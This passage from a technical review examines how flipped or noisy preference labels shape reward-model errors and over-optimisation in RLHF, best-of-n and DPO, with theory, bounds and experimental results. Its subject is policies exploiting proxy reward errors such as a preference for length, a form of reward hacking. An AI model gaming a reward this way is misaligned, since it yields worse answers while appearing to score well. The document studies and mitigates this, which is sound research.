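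Their construction makes a few very high-scoring responses slightly more common. If the chance of a proxy reward above t is t⁻³, a policy that puts 1% of its probability on responses scoring above 1,000 raises average proxy reward by at least about 10, with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. Putting 0.01% on responses scoring above 100,000 achieves a similar gain with 0.0024 nats. If rewards instead followed a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, a gain of 10 would require 50 nats.

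These policies leave at least 99% of their output almost unchanged, so average gold reward hardly moves unless gold reward itself takes extreme values. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart. They also find it in a second model of optimisation, which keeps only responses whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold. If the error is independent of gold reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail than gold reward does, average gold reward returns to its starting level as the threshold rises. Moderate thresholds give a higher average, so gold reward must rise to a peak and then fall, though with independent error it never falls below the starting level.

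By contrast, when error is independent and light-tailed, Kwa and colleagues find that gold reward grows without limit as the KL penalty approaches zero, provided gold reward has no upper bound.

Existing reward models seem to have light tails. The team scored 16,000 responses from Meta's Llama 7B-chat with an open reward model, Starling 7B-alpha, and the scores looked roughly normal. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. A policy that used the highest-scoring one 1% of the time would be more than 13 nats from Llama but gain less than 0.03 in average reward. The search covered only a tiny fraction of possible responses, and light-tailed scores suggest but do not prove that the errors are light-tailed.

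Label flips are unlikely to cause heavy-tailed reward errors. Chowdhury and colleagues study a linear reward model with bounded features and parameters, so its errors cannot exceed a fixed size, however many labels flip. If flips cause a peak in such a model, it is more likely because the errors depend on the response than because they have heavy tails.

### Error that depends on the response

Kwa and colleagues try to explain why Gao, Schulman and Hilton saw gold reward fall even though reward models appear to have light tails. Their preferred explanation is that error and quality are related, so the responses that a reward model overrates most also tend to be poor. They also say that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open models they tested.

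An error can be light-tailed and zero on average at every level of quality, and still cause a decline. In an example from the same paper, gold reward follows a standard normal distribution. The proxy is exact for responses more than one standard deviation from the mean, but it adds an error with standard deviation 2 to all the others. Keeping only responses with proxy rewards above 1 raises average gold reward to 0.74. Raising the threshold to 3 lowers it to 0.34, because most responses that score so highly are mediocre ones with lucky errors. (The paper gives the eventual limit as 0, but with these numbers gold reward slowly climbs back towards 1.)

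Limited preference data can produce errors of this kind, because a reward model learns least about responses that labellers rarely compared. Chowdhury and colleagues' bounds show this effect for features of a fixed size. The minimum squared error in the reward parameters is d times as large, where d is the number of features, as the minimum when each error is weighted by how often the comparisons involve it. A reward model can therefore predict held-out labels well and still misjudge unusual responses.

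A small example shows how this leads to over-optimisation. Suppose 99.9% of the starting policy's responses have quality spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the reward model scores them exactly. The other 0.1% are worthless (quality 0) but receive the highest score. As n grows, best-of-n first selects better responses and then increasingly selects worthless ones, so average quality peaks at 0.94 when n = 31 and drops to 0.37 at n = 1,000. If extra label noise raised the overrated share to 0.4%, quality would peak at 0.88 when n = 15.

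Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, describe this weakness with a coverage coefficient. For a target policy π and a starting policy π₀,

C = average of π(y)/π₀(y), over responses y drawn from π.

A policy that draws evenly from the best 1% of the starting policy's responses has C = 100. If s is the root-mean-square error of the reward model on the starting policy's responses, the average size of its error on the target policy's responses is at most s√C. An error of 0.03 can therefore become 0.3 when C = 100. The team also proves that no selection method completely solves this problem. For any method, there are cases in which it falls short of some policy with coverage C by at least a quarter of s√C, however many samples it draws.

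### χ² regularisation

A KL penalty allows a policy to make very rare responses much more common, because the penalty depends on the logarithm of the probability ratio. The χ² divergence depends on the ratio itself and equals (C − 1)/2, where C is the coverage coefficient, so penalising it limits C directly. In the heavy-tailed example, where responses with a combined probability of one in a billion rise to 1%, the KL distance is 0.15 nats but the χ² divergence is about 50,000.

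The ideal policy under a χ² penalty multiplies the probability of each response by (reward − λ)/β, or by zero if that is negative, where λ makes the probabilities add up to one. At β = 0.1, overrating one response by 1 adds about 10 to its multiplier. Under a KL penalty, the same error multiplies the response's odds by about 22,000.

Huang and colleagues use this rule to select among sampled responses. The penalty limits optimisation however many samples they draw, so their guarantee does not weaken with more. The penalty that minimises their bound is proportional to s/√C. Doubling the reward error therefore doubles both the recommended penalty and the bound on lost quality.

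### Can gold reward turn more than once?

Khalaf and colleagues prove that average gold reward either moves in one direction or has exactly one turning point under selection methods that shift probability steadily towards higher proxy scores, including best-of-n. Gold reward can therefore rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

As worded, the theorem covers any bounded, non-negative gold reward, which is too broad. Suppose the gold reward is 0 for responses in the bottom 90% of proxy scores, 1 for the next 9.9%, 0 for the next 0.099% and 1 for the top 0.001%. Best-of-n then gives an average gold reward of 0.93 at n = 30, 0.06 at n = 5,000 and almost 1 at n = 1,000,000, so the average has two turning points.

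The conclusion does hold for best-of-n if average gold reward, plotted against proxy score, has at most one peak or trough. This condition seems plausible when errors are concentrated among the highest scores. Label noise could then move the single peak, remove it or create one, but the theorem does not determine which.

### Bounds for private labels

Theorists have also studied how much quality private labels can cost when the learning method takes the noise into account. Chowdhury and colleagues assume a linear reward with d bounded features, Bradley–Terry labels and randomisation before the developer sees any label. On the scale that weights errors by how often comparisons involve them, they show that the squared error of any reward estimate must be at least on the order of

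d/M + d/((e^ε − 1)² M).

The second term is the extra error from privacy, and the paper's estimator matches this rate. Both terms shrink at the same speed, so more data does not reduce the privacy error relative to the other term. If the developer may see the true labels and only has to protect the result, the extra error shrinks like 1/M rather than 1/√M.

That estimator uses the corrected loss described earlier. Chowdhury and colleagues also analysed a simpler approach, which fits the probabilities of the randomised labels by maximum likelihood, but their guarantee for it held only when the privacy budget ε exceeded the largest possible reward margin. Weng, He and Zhou (2026), in *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment*, removed this restriction and showed that maximum likelihood achieves a near-optimal rate at any ε. The likelihood must include the known flip rate, because training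 with the ordinary loss on flipped labels still shrinks the margins.

Weng and colleagues also give a bound for a private form of DPO with added χ² regularisation. The shortfall in average gold reward, compared with any chosen target policy, is at most on the order of

κ × c(ε) × √(log(number of candidate policies)/M).

Here κ contains √C, where C is the target policy's coverage coefficient. The bound assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, that responses are sampled from the starting policy, that the candidate policies include the ideal regularised policy, and that the rewards implied by those candidates can differ only by a limited amount. Ordinary DPO needs good coverage of every candidate policy (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025, *Square χPO*), whereas χ² regularisation needs it only for the target.

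The constants are too large for practical predictions. κ also includes e^(2R), where R is the largest possible reward. At R = 4, this term alone is about 3,000.

Wu and colleagues obtain a faster rate of roughly c(ε)²/M. They also use pessimism, subtracting an allowance for uncertainty from each estimated reward before optimising. Their rate is faster mainly because they measure success by gold reward minus the KL penalty at a fixed β, and the loss on that objective grows with the square of the reward error. Because this objective penalises distance from the starting policy, it does not show where gold reward alone would peak.

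In all these results, making labels locally private is like shrinking the dataset by a factor of about c(ε)². The bounds limit how much quality a well-chosen method can lose, but they do not show how quality changes as optimisation increases.

### Corruption before and after privatising

Tampering or recording errors may make some labels wrong, and these errors need not be random. The theory usually assumes that a fraction a of the labels comes from an arbitrary bad source. It matters whether this corruption happens before or after randomised response.

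Suppose 80% of people prefer one response. Scoring each vote as +1 or −1 gives an average of 0.6. At ε = ln 3, randomised response halves this to 0.3, and the developer doubles the result to recover 0.6. If an attacker replaces 5% of the votes with −1 before randomisation, the recovered average falls to 0.52. If the attacker replaces them after randomisation, it falls to 0.47, because the developer's correction also doubles the false votes. At ε = 0.5, tampering after randomisation lowers the recovered average to 0.37, while tampering before it still gives 0.52.

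*A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* shows that corruption is harder to handle when it comes after privatisation, even with linear rewards, for both RLHF and DPO. For more general models, Zhou and colleagues bounded the extra loss by a multiple of √a when corruption comes first and √(c(ε)a) when it comes second. Weng and colleagues improved these bounds to multiples of a and c(ε)a for the same algorithm. The improvement is large when a is small, since 1% corruption contributes 0.01 instead of 0.1 when it comes first. Existing lower bounds for simpler problems show that the new dependence on a and ε is the best possible.

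More data does not remove this error, because the estimate of the average above converges to 0.52 or 0.47. False votes that favour some flaw can therefore cause over-optimisation even with unlimited data.

### How a larger error changes the best n

Huang and colleagues also bound how far best-of-n can fall short of a target policy with coverage coefficient C. Leaving out constants, with R as the largest possible reward and s as the reward model's error, the bound is

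R × C × log(R/s)/n + s√n.

As best-of-n draws more responses, the first term falls because the sample is more likely to include a good one. The second term rises because best-of-n is also more likely to select a response that the reward model overrates.

If R = 1 and the logarithm is treated as a constant absorbed into C, the bound becomes C/n + s√n. It is smallest at n = (2C/s)^(2/3), so doubling the error s multiplies the best n by 2^(−2/3), or about 0.63.

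The table uses C = 10 and a reward error of 0.01 with clean labels. It assumes all the reward error comes from limited data, so label flips multiply the error by 1/(1 − 2p).

| Flip rate | Reward error s | n that minimises the bound | KL distance at that n | Bound on lost quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 159 | 4.1 nats | 0.19 |
| 0.1 | 0.0125 | 137 | 3.9 nats | 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.020 | 100 | 3.6 nats | 0.30 |
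| 0.4 | 0.050 | 54 | 3.0 nats | 0.55 |

At p = 0.25 the best n falls by more than a third, but this moves the peak by less than half a nat of KL distance. An experiment that tested only a few widely spaced values of n could easily miss this shift. The bound on lost quality rises by 59% over the same step, which suggests that a lower peak would be easier to detect than an earlier one.

These values of n minimise a bound, so they do not predict where the peak would be in an experiment. In the example with independent normal errors, the bound still has a best n even though gold reward never falls. The error s also includes any shrinkage of the scores, which has no effect on best-of-n if the order of responses stays the same. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that squared error may be a conservative measure.

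The factor of 0.63 also depends on the form of the bound. With the logarithm included and R = 1, doubling the error from 0.01 to 0.02 multiplies the best n by 0.57. Huang and colleagues prove a tighter bound for cases where the target policy never makes any response more than a fixed number of times as likely as the starting policy does. The best n under this bound is proportional to log(R/s), so the same doubling multiplies it by only 0.85. In the earlier example with worthless responses, raising their share from 0.1% to 0.4% doubles the root-mean-square error and roughly halves the n at which quality actually peaks.

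## What label noise does to the reward model itself

Theory predicts that flipped labels shrink a reward model's margins and, when data are limited, make some of its scores wrong. Researchers can look for both effects on a fixed set of test pairs without training a policy.

### Accuracy falls slowly while margins shrink

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained reward models on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of human choices between two assistant replies. Wu randomly swapped the labels on 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the 160,800 training pairs and left the 8,552 test pairs unchanged. Wu then trained each model for one pass through the data with the standard loss, starting from either DeBERTa-v3-base (86 million parameters, five random seeds) or Gemma-2-2B (2 billion parameters, three seeds).

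The table shows how much accuracy DeBERTa lost on the test pairs. Its accuracy fell to chance when 50% of the labels were swapped, so the model trained on clean labels was about 17 points above chance.

| Labels swapped | Accuracy lost | Share of the lead over chance lost |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points | 5% |
| 20% | 2.5 points | 14% |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 26% |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 100% |

Wu describes accuracy as virtually unchanged by the time the margins have halved. That is fair when 10% of the labels are swapped, but not at 30%, where the model has lost a quarter of its lead.

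Accuracy also doesn't show changes that cancel out. With 10% of labels swapped, DeBERTa ranked 11.3% of the test pairs in the opposite order to the clean model. Accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, so about 6.1% of pairs must have gone from right to wrong and 5.2% from wrong to right. With 30% swapped, the share of pairs ranked in the opposite order rose to 20.4%. Some of these differences would probably also appear between two clean training runs.

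The margins shrank much faster than accuracy fell. Wu fitted an S-shaped curve to the average margin in favour of the labelled winner, and estimated that it halves at 16.3% swaps for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma. With unlimited data, swapping a fraction p of the labels leaves at most 1 − 2p of the average margin, so the margin should halve at 25% swaps or earlier. DeBERTa fits this prediction, but Gemma doesn't. Errors already present in HH-RLHF can't explain Gemma's result, because further swaps shrink whatever preference remains by at least the same factor. Gemma may differ because the prediction assumes that training reaches the lowest possible loss, which a single pass may not do. The Gemma estimate also rests on three seeds and falls between two of the swap rates Wu tested.

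On these test pairs, noise mostly made the reward model less confident, and confident errors did not become more common. The share of predictions that were both confident and correct fell from 39% with clean labels to almost zero with 50% of labels swapped. However, the test pairs come from the same source as the training data, so they provide little evidence about the unusual responses that an optimised policy may produce.

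### Results on other datasets

In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) flipped labels in four public preference datasets and trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. They conclude that performance hardly changes until 30–40% of labels are flipped. At 30%, the models kept between 78.9% and 95.4% of the accuracy they reached without flipping.

These percentages overstate how well the models did, because guessing already gets half the pairs right. The lowest figure, 78.9% of clean accuracy, comes from Meta's Llama2-7B on HH-RLHF. If the model's clean accuracy was about 67%, as DeBERTa's was in Wu's experiment, it fell to about 53%, barely better than chance. On UltraFeedback, a dataset with AI-generated labels, every model kept at least 93% of its clean accuracy.

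Wu suggests that larger reward models may tolerate more noise, since Gemma's margins lasted longer than DeBERTa's. Shen and colleagues' results don't support this for accuracy. Llama2-7B kept a smaller share of its accuracy than the 350-million and 1-billion-parameter models on all four datasets.

Shen and colleagues also found that predicted probabilities moved towards 50% as they flipped more labels, as shrinking margins would imply. They measured expected calibration error, the average gap between the probabilities a model gives and how often its predictions are correct. For a model trained on UltraFeedback, this error fell from 0.183 with clean labels to 0.086 when 30% were flipped.

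Flips pull preference probabilities towards 50%, so a model that fitted the noisy labels perfectly would be underconfident about clean pairs. Calibration error probably fell because the original model was overconfident and shrinking its margins happened to correct some of that. The fall does not mean that noise made the reward model better at judging responses. Shen and colleagues point out that even a trivial predictor can have no calibration error. In their test, a predictor that gave every pair a probability of 50% would have none, even though it could not rank anything.

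### Growing reliance on length

In Wu's experiment, the correlation between reward scores and response length rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.22 with 10% and 20% of labels swapped, and to 0.29 with 30% swapped. Noise therefore did more than shrink the scores, which would have left the correlation unchanged. A likely reason is that every pair provides evidence about length, so a model can still learn to use length from noisy labels, while rarer signs of quality appear in fewer pairs and are easier to lose.

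Wu says the correlation grew from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.39 at 50% swaps, but the first figure is a Pearson correlation, which uses the scores themselves, and the second is a Spearman correlation, which uses only their ranks. The Pearson correlation at 50% swaps was 0.15, slightly lower than with clean labels. The Spearman correlation doesn't depend on the size of the gaps between scores, so it can be large even when the model gives all responses nearly the same score. Labels are also random at 50% swaps and favour neither long nor short responses, so the direction of the model's length preference was probably due to chance. The rise to 0.29 at 30% swaps is better evidence that noise increases reliance on length.

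This matters for over-optimisation because a preference for length is a consistent error, which a policy can exploit by writing longer responses. Random flips could thus strengthen a bias already in the data. But Wu calculated the correlations across responses to many prompts, whereas a policy gains only by choosing a longer response to the same prompt. The correlations therefore don't show how much longer an optimised policy's responses would become.

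### The effect depends on which labels are wrong

Wu also trained models after reversing 30% of labels, choosing either the pairs with the largest margins or those with the smallest. Reversing the large-margin pairs left most of the signal intact, and DeBERTa ranked 23% of test pairs differently from the clean model. Reversing the small-margin pairs nearly destroyed the signal and raised that figure to 40%, close to the 44% from reversing half of all labels at random.

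One would expect the opposite if a clean reward model had measured the margins, because reversing its clearest pairs should teach the new model to prefer worse responses, while reversing near-ties should change little. Wu does not say which model measured the margins, or whether a margin counted as negative when that model disagreed with the label. Without those details, it is hard to know how far to trust the contrast.

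Wu's test also differs from ordinary uncertainty about close pairs because it reversed every label in the chosen group. An annotator who cannot tell two responses apart still chooses the better one about half the time. In Aouad and colleagues' experiment, noise from this ordinary uncertainty barely changed how peak gold reward grew with more data.

Simulations in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) give a clearer example of why the pattern of errors matters. In these simulations, preference labels were more likely to be flipped when the two responses differed in a feature unrelated to the true preference. When the features followed a normal distribution, the model still learned the right relative weights for them. When the distribution was skewed, the wrong labels distorted these relative weights, which changes how the model ranks responses.

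Labels can also be wrong about the strength of a preference. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on HelpSteer2, a dataset where people graded each comparison on a seven-point scale from −3 (much worse) to +3 (much better). Their method learns thresholds that divide the reward margin into seven ranges, one for each grade. They tested it with an 8-billion-parameter language model under two kinds of noise.

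The first kind of noise moved each affected grade up or down by one step. The team calls this systematic noise, but the direction was random for each label. It could turn a slight preference into a tie but could never reverse it. Even when the team moved every label, the model's accuracy on RewardBench, a public test of reward models, was 84.6%, compared with 84.3% for clean labels. Random errors in strength therefore did little harm to the model's rankings. The experiment does not cover a bias that all annotators share, such as a liking for copied text.

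The second kind of noise replaced some labels with a grade drawn at random from all seven. If a share c of labels is random, the average preference is multiplied by 1 − c, the same as if c/2 of the labels were flipped. The table uses this to convert random shares to flip rates. RM-Bench is a second public test.

| Labels replaced | Equivalent flip rate | RewardBench accuracy | RM-Bench accuracy |
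|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 84.3% | 65.4% |
| 25% | 12.5% | 80.4% | 65.5% |
| 50% | 25% | 75.7% | 62.9% |
| 75% | 37.5% | 72.2% | 59.7% |
| 100% | 50% | 53.2% | 45.2% |

The model trained with 25% random labels matched the clean one on RM-Bench but scored 3.9 points lower on RewardBench. Afsharrad and colleagues conclude that the two models match. The RewardBench drop could partly be chance, because scores under the first kind of noise also varied by almost 4 points without getting steadily worse.

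With clean labels, they also found that graded feedback made the reward model's mistakes smaller. When an ordinary model ranked a RewardBench pair wrongly, it scored the worse response higher by 3.8 on average, compared with 0.5 for the model trained with graded feedback. Large mistakes can mislead PPO. However, the difference may partly reflect the scale of the two models' rewards, since the graded method penalises large thresholds.

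### Best-of-n with noisy reward models

Wu then tested how well the noisy reward models choose between responses. Gemma-3n-E4B, a small language model from Google, wrote 64 responses to each of 200 prompts. Each reward model selected the response it scored highest from sets of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to all 64, and the clean reward model's score served as the gold reward. With clean labels, selection raised gold reward by 0.335. The gain shrank as the swap rate rose and was effectively zero at 50%.

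The proxy reward rose with n at every swap rate, including 50%. Wu calls this an illusion of optimisation, but it would happen with any scoring method, even a random number generator, because the highest of 64 scores is usually higher than the highest of 8. The useful evidence is the gold reward, which stayed flat at 50% swaps. Selection no longer improved responses, but it did not make them worse, so the gap between proxy and gold reward widened without gold reward starting to fall.

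The experiment could easily have missed a turning point because it stopped at best-of-64, which is only about 3.2 nats from the starting policy. Gao, Schulman and Hilton continued to about 10 nats.

The gold model is also a weak measure of true quality, because it learned from the same human labels as the proxies. If those labels favour long responses, the gold model will also score long responses higher. Wu estimates that 10–15% of HH-RLHF labels were already wrong, based on 63% agreement between researchers and annotators. That estimate looks low, since two groups that each made independent errors on 25% of pairs would agree about 63% of the time. If the clean proxy was the same trained model as the gold model, no policy could over-optimise it.

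### Why similar accuracy can hide different over-optimisation

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter language model, flipping a different share of the labels for each. They used each model as the gold model with the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 gold-proxy pairs. They optimised against every reward model, using best-of-n with n = 1,280 (6.2 nats) and PPO without a KL penalty. For each pair, they compared the gain in gold reward from optimising against the proxy with the gain from optimising against the gold model directly.

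More accurate proxies generally gave better policies. The rank correlation between accuracy and this measure of success was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO, but proxies with similar accuracy sometimes gave quite different results. In a separate set of PPO runs, a KL penalty with β = 0.05 raised the correlation from 0.48 to 0.67.

Calibration error barely correlated with success (0.17 for best-of-n and 0.06 for PPO), so the better calibration that Shen and colleagues saw with noisy labels is poor evidence that a policy will do better. Calibration could matter more for PPO with a KL penalty, which is sensitive to reward scale, but Wen and colleagues did not test that.

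To see what accuracy can predict, they assumed normally distributed gold reward and independent normal error. Accuracy then determines how much gold reward rises for each unit of proxy reward. They calculated the relation numerically, but it simplifies to

gain in gold reward / gain in proxy reward = cos²(π × (1 − accuracy)).

At 75% accuracy, gold reward rises half as fast as proxy reward, and at 67% it rises about a quarter as fast. However, gold reward never falls with this kind of error.

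A very accurate reward model can still cause over-optimisation if its few errors give the highest scores to bad responses. In the earlier example, where 0.1% of responses are worthless but receive the highest score, the reward model ranks 99.8% of random pairs correctly. Raising the worthless share to 0.4% lowers accuracy only to 99.2%, but the best n falls from 31 to 15. That 0.6-point drop in accuracy is smaller than the 0.9-point drop Wu measured at 10% swaps.

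Wen and colleagues saw both patterns in their best-of-n experiments. Gold reward hardly fell for any of the proxies they plotted when the gold model was trained without flipped labels, but it fell noticeably for nearly all of them when the gold model was trained with 15% of labels flipped, even at similar accuracy. They attribute the decline to errors more complex than independent noise.

The first case is useful evidence about random flips because the proxies and the gold model started from the same language model and used the same training pairs, so flipped labels were the main difference between them. The flips did not produce a clear decline up to 6.2 nats. In the second case, the gold model was also trained on wrong labels, so some of the decline may reflect errors in the gold model. The choice of gold model can therefore determine whether an experiment shows over-optimisation.

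*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns that accuracy on benchmark pairs can mislead because training uses the reward model to score the policy's own responses. But when Wen and colleagues built test pairs from the starting policy's responses instead, the link between accuracy and success became weaker for best-of-n and only slightly stronger for PPO. The starting policy rarely writes the responses that heavy optimisation favours.

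The quality of the test responses mattered more than which language model wrote them. For best-of-n, accuracy best predicted success when the preferred response ranked in the middle of the gold ranking and the rejected one ranked lower. For PPO, which moved the policy further, accuracy was most predictive on pairs of high-ranked and middle-ranked responses.

Optimisation can also cause harm without lowering average performance. *CriticHack* (2026), a study of reward models for robots, describes cases where optimisation made the robot succeed more often but also made one kind of failure more common.

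Tests on ordinary preference pairs can show whether label noise has shrunk a reward model's margins, made its rankings less accurate or increased its reliance on length. The point at which further optimisation starts to lower the gold reward depends on errors among the high-scoring responses that optimisation selects, so finding it requires optimising a policy against the noisy reward model and tracking the gold reward.

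## Experiments that optimise against reward models trained on flipped labels

*AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) gave an early sign that label noise affects over-optimisation, although its aim was to simulate human annotators so that researchers could compare training methods without paying people for new labels each time. When the simulated labels had too little noise, policies seemed to keep improving however hard the team optimised them, unlike policies trained with human labels.

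### Human labels and simulated ones

The team trained LLaMA 7B, a language model from Meta, to follow instructions. They then collected preference labels for its responses to 10,000 instructions from three sources:

- crowdworkers
- GPT-4, with a single prompt and no random sampling
- a pool of 13 simulated annotators, made from three OpenAI models with varied prompts, whose labels the team reversed 25% of the time

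They trained a reward model on each source's labels and optimised against it with PPO, best-of-n and expert iteration, which fine-tunes a model on its own best-of-n responses. They measured quality by win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge preferred the new policy's response to one from an older OpenAI model. As optimisation continued, the win rate rose and then fell with labels from humans and the noisy pool, but did not fall with GPT-4's labels.

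The team also measured how often a single label disagreed with the majority of three others from the same source. This rate overstates the error rate, because the majority is sometimes wrong too. If each label is wrong with probability q, a majority of three is wrong with probability 3q² − 2q³. The third column of the table gives the q that matches the measured disagreement. A label counts as wrong here if it differs from its source's usual choice, so q excludes any bias that the whole source shares.

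| Source of labels | Disagreement with majority of three | Implied error rate | Did the win rate eventually fall? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, one prompt | 10% | 8% | No |
| Pool of 13, no flips | 26% | 20% | No (best-of-n only) |
| People | 35% | 27% | Yes |
| Pool of 13, 25% flipped | 43% | 34% | Yes |

The win rate fell only for the two noisier sources, which fits the team's hypothesis that variable labels are partly responsible for over-optimisation. But people, GPT-4 and the pool each judged the policies trained on their own labels. The difference between the human and GPT-4 results could therefore come from differences in their preferences as well as in their consistency.

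An ablation in which Dubois and colleagues added flips and the pool separately gives better evidence about flips. Without added flips, best-of-n kept raising the win rate as n grew, whether the labels came from GPT-4 or from the pool. They report that over-optimisation was strongest when they combined the pool with flips, and that it also seemed to occur with flips alone. Flips can therefore make the win rate decline at levels of optimisation where it does not decline with cleaner labels.

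In one comparison, people judged policies trained on different labels. The policy trained with PPO on the noisy pool's labels won 43% of the time, about the same as the model it started from (44%). The policy trained on GPT-4's labels won 50%, and the one trained on human labels won 55%. The simulated judge rated the noisy pool's policy the best of its run, with a win rate 10 points above the starting model's. These results suggest that noise lowers the peak win rate, but the pool also included models weaker than GPT-4, whose preferences may have been worse regardless of the noise.

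The results are less informative about where the peak falls. The best policy from the noisy pool came at step 40 of 390, but there is no peak with GPT-4's labels to compare it with. For human labels, the team reports best-of-16 as the best method apart from PPO, with a win rate of 51%. But their main table gives 50.7% for best-of-1,024, so either the win rate was the same at both values of n or one of the tables has the wrong n.

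They also plotted win rate against average proxy reward. Noise shrinks the proxy's scores, so the positions of the peaks are hard to compare between sources. After tuning, they used a KL penalty of 0.02 with human labels and 0.002 with the noisier simulated ones, and they note that a suitable penalty depends on the scale of the rewards. Noisier labels should therefore need a lower penalty, but the error rates in the table would shrink rewards by only about a third, so something else must explain most of the tenfold difference.

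### Flipping a gold model's labels

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* repeated the design of Gao, Schulman and Hilton with open models and added flipped labels. The gold reward model, which can score every policy by the same standard, was AlpacaFarm's 7-billion-parameter reward model, trained on human preferences. A 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model generated two responses to each of 46,000 prompts, and the gold model labelled one as better.

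The team trained proxies with 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion parameters. Most experiments used the 44-million-parameter proxy with either clean labels or 25% of labels flipped, and an extra set had 35% flipped. The team trained each proxy for five passes through the data, which gave it more opportunity to memorise wrong labels than Wu's reward models, which were trained for one pass.

The 25% flip rate is meant to imitate disagreement between human annotators, who agree on 60–75% of pairs in the cited studies. If two annotators each err independently on 25% of pairs, they agree on 62.5% of them, which is near the low end of that range.

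The best-of-n experiments went up to n = 12,500, a KL divergence of about 8.4 nats, on 1,000 prompts. Generating and scoring the responses took about 700 GPU-hours. The PPO experiments trained for 3,000 steps. Results for a single reward model are averages over five proxy reward models that differed only in their random seeds.

Khalaf and colleagues reused the responses and gold scores from this experiment to vary label noise and training set size together. They trained 44-million-parameter proxies on 10,000, 20,000, 46,000 or 80,000 pairs, with either clean labels or 25% of labels flipped, and repeated each combination with four random seeds. Each proxy scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts.

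### Noise makes the decline easier to see

The Cambridge and UCL team used noisy labels even when they reproduced the earlier scaling results because over-optimisation was otherwise difficult to observe in the range of n that was feasible for them, according to an appendix to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. With 25% of labels flipped, over-optimisation was visible, and larger proxies and larger datasets improved gold reward much as Gao and colleagues had found with clean labels.

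Gold reward sometimes fell even when the proxy was trained on clean labels. Among the 44-million-parameter proxies trained without noise, best-of-n did not over-optimise the one with the highest validation loss, but it did over-optimise others with lower losses. These proxies had the same training data and settings, so chance differences in training were enough to determine whether gold reward fell within 8.4 nats. A researcher who trained only one proxy at each flip rate could easily mistake such a difference for an effect of noise.

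Khalaf and colleagues also saw gold reward fall for some proxies trained on clean labels. The decline was stronger with flipped labels and clearer with fewer training pairs. Their results support the ablation in AlpacaFarm, but they used a gold model instead of simulated judges and ran several seeds for each setting.

These results seem to conflict with those of Wen and colleagues, who saw hardly any decline from flipped labels when their gold model had clean training labels. But their proxies had 8 billion parameters rather than 44 million, and they stopped optimising at 6.2 nats. Either difference could hide a decline. Wu also found no decline in a best-of-n test, but that test went only to 3.2 nats.

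With PPO, a policy trained on a single noisy reward model over-optimised unless the KL penalty was large. With 25% of labels flipped, the Cambridge and UCL team needed a penalty of 0.2 to eliminate the decline in gold reward, but a penalty that large significantly reduced the gold reward the policy achieved. Of the penalties they tried, 0.01 gave the highest final gold reward.

### Where the peak falls

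The experiments with flipped gold labels show their peaks only on graphs, without numerical positions. The more visible decline with noisy labels still suggests an earlier peak, if best-of-n follows the formula that Gao and colleagues fitted, d(α − βd). Under that formula, gold reward falls by βx² between the peak and the end of the experiment, where x is the distance between them, so noise can increase the drop only by increasing β or x. A larger x means an earlier peak because the end point is fixed. A larger β also means an earlier peak, since the peak is at α/(2β), unless noise also increases α, the early gain from optimisation. That seems unlikely.

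For example, suppose clean labels give α = 0.6 and β = 0.12 (made-up values). Gold reward then peaks at 0.75, at 6.25 nats (n of about 1,400), and drops by only 0.02 by the end of a best-of-12,500 experiment. If noise lowers α to 0.4 and leaves β unchanged, gold reward peaks at 0.33, at 2.8 nats (n of about 43), and drops by 0.18 by the end of the same experiment. An experimenter could therefore miss the decline with clean labels but see it clearly with noisy ones.

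The formula doesn't fit every proxy. Khalaf and colleagues describe cases where gold reward fell from the start, so n = 1 was best. In some runs with 25% flips, trained on 20,000 or 80,000 pairs, gold reward fell or stayed flat at small and medium n, then rose at large n. They call this reward grokking and leave it for later work. It makes little sense to ask how far noise moved the peak for these proxies.

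The late rise deserves some caution because best-of-n experiments reuse responses. To save computation, the Cambridge and UCL team averaged over every possible selection of n responses from a larger set. If the set has 12,600 responses, 99% of the possible selections of 12,500 include the response with the highest proxy reward. The end of the curve therefore depends almost entirely on one response per prompt. Averaging over hundreds of prompts reduces the role of luck, but four seeds are too few to estimate how often the late rise occurs.

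The best KL penalty gives weak evidence about how label flips affect PPO. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, PPO against a single reward model reached its highest final gold reward with a penalty of 0.01, both with clean labels and with 25% of labels flipped. Flips shrink the reward margins, so the same penalty restrains a policy more when its reward model was trained on flipped labels. If the best penalty stayed the same, the best policy under flipped labels would therefore be closer to its starting point than the best policy under clean labels. However, the team tried only a few penalties and could have missed a modest shift in the best value.

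The KL distances in the PPO experiments are also on an unusual scale, because the team estimated them as the average of ½(log ratio)², where the ratio is a response's probability under the new policy divided by that under the old one. This estimate is close to the true KL distance when the policy has barely moved, but it can be far too high later. If the formula is taken as written, a reading of 150 implies a true distance of at most √(2 × 150), or about 17 nats. Peaks on this axis therefore can't be compared directly with those from best-of-n, as the paper warns.

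Training steps are also hard to compare. PPO moved the policy more slowly with the 1.3-billion-parameter proxy, so the team doubled training with that proxy to 6,000 steps. A later peak could therefore result from slower policy change rather than a more accurate reward model.

### Peak height and the proxy–gold gap

Most of the available results are final scores, which can be reduced by either a lower peak or a steeper decline during optimisation. At n = 12,500, ensembles of reward models beat single ones by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with 25% of labels flipped. Single models therefore missed more of what they could have learned when the labels were noisy, but these figures don't show how much of the loss came from a lower peak.

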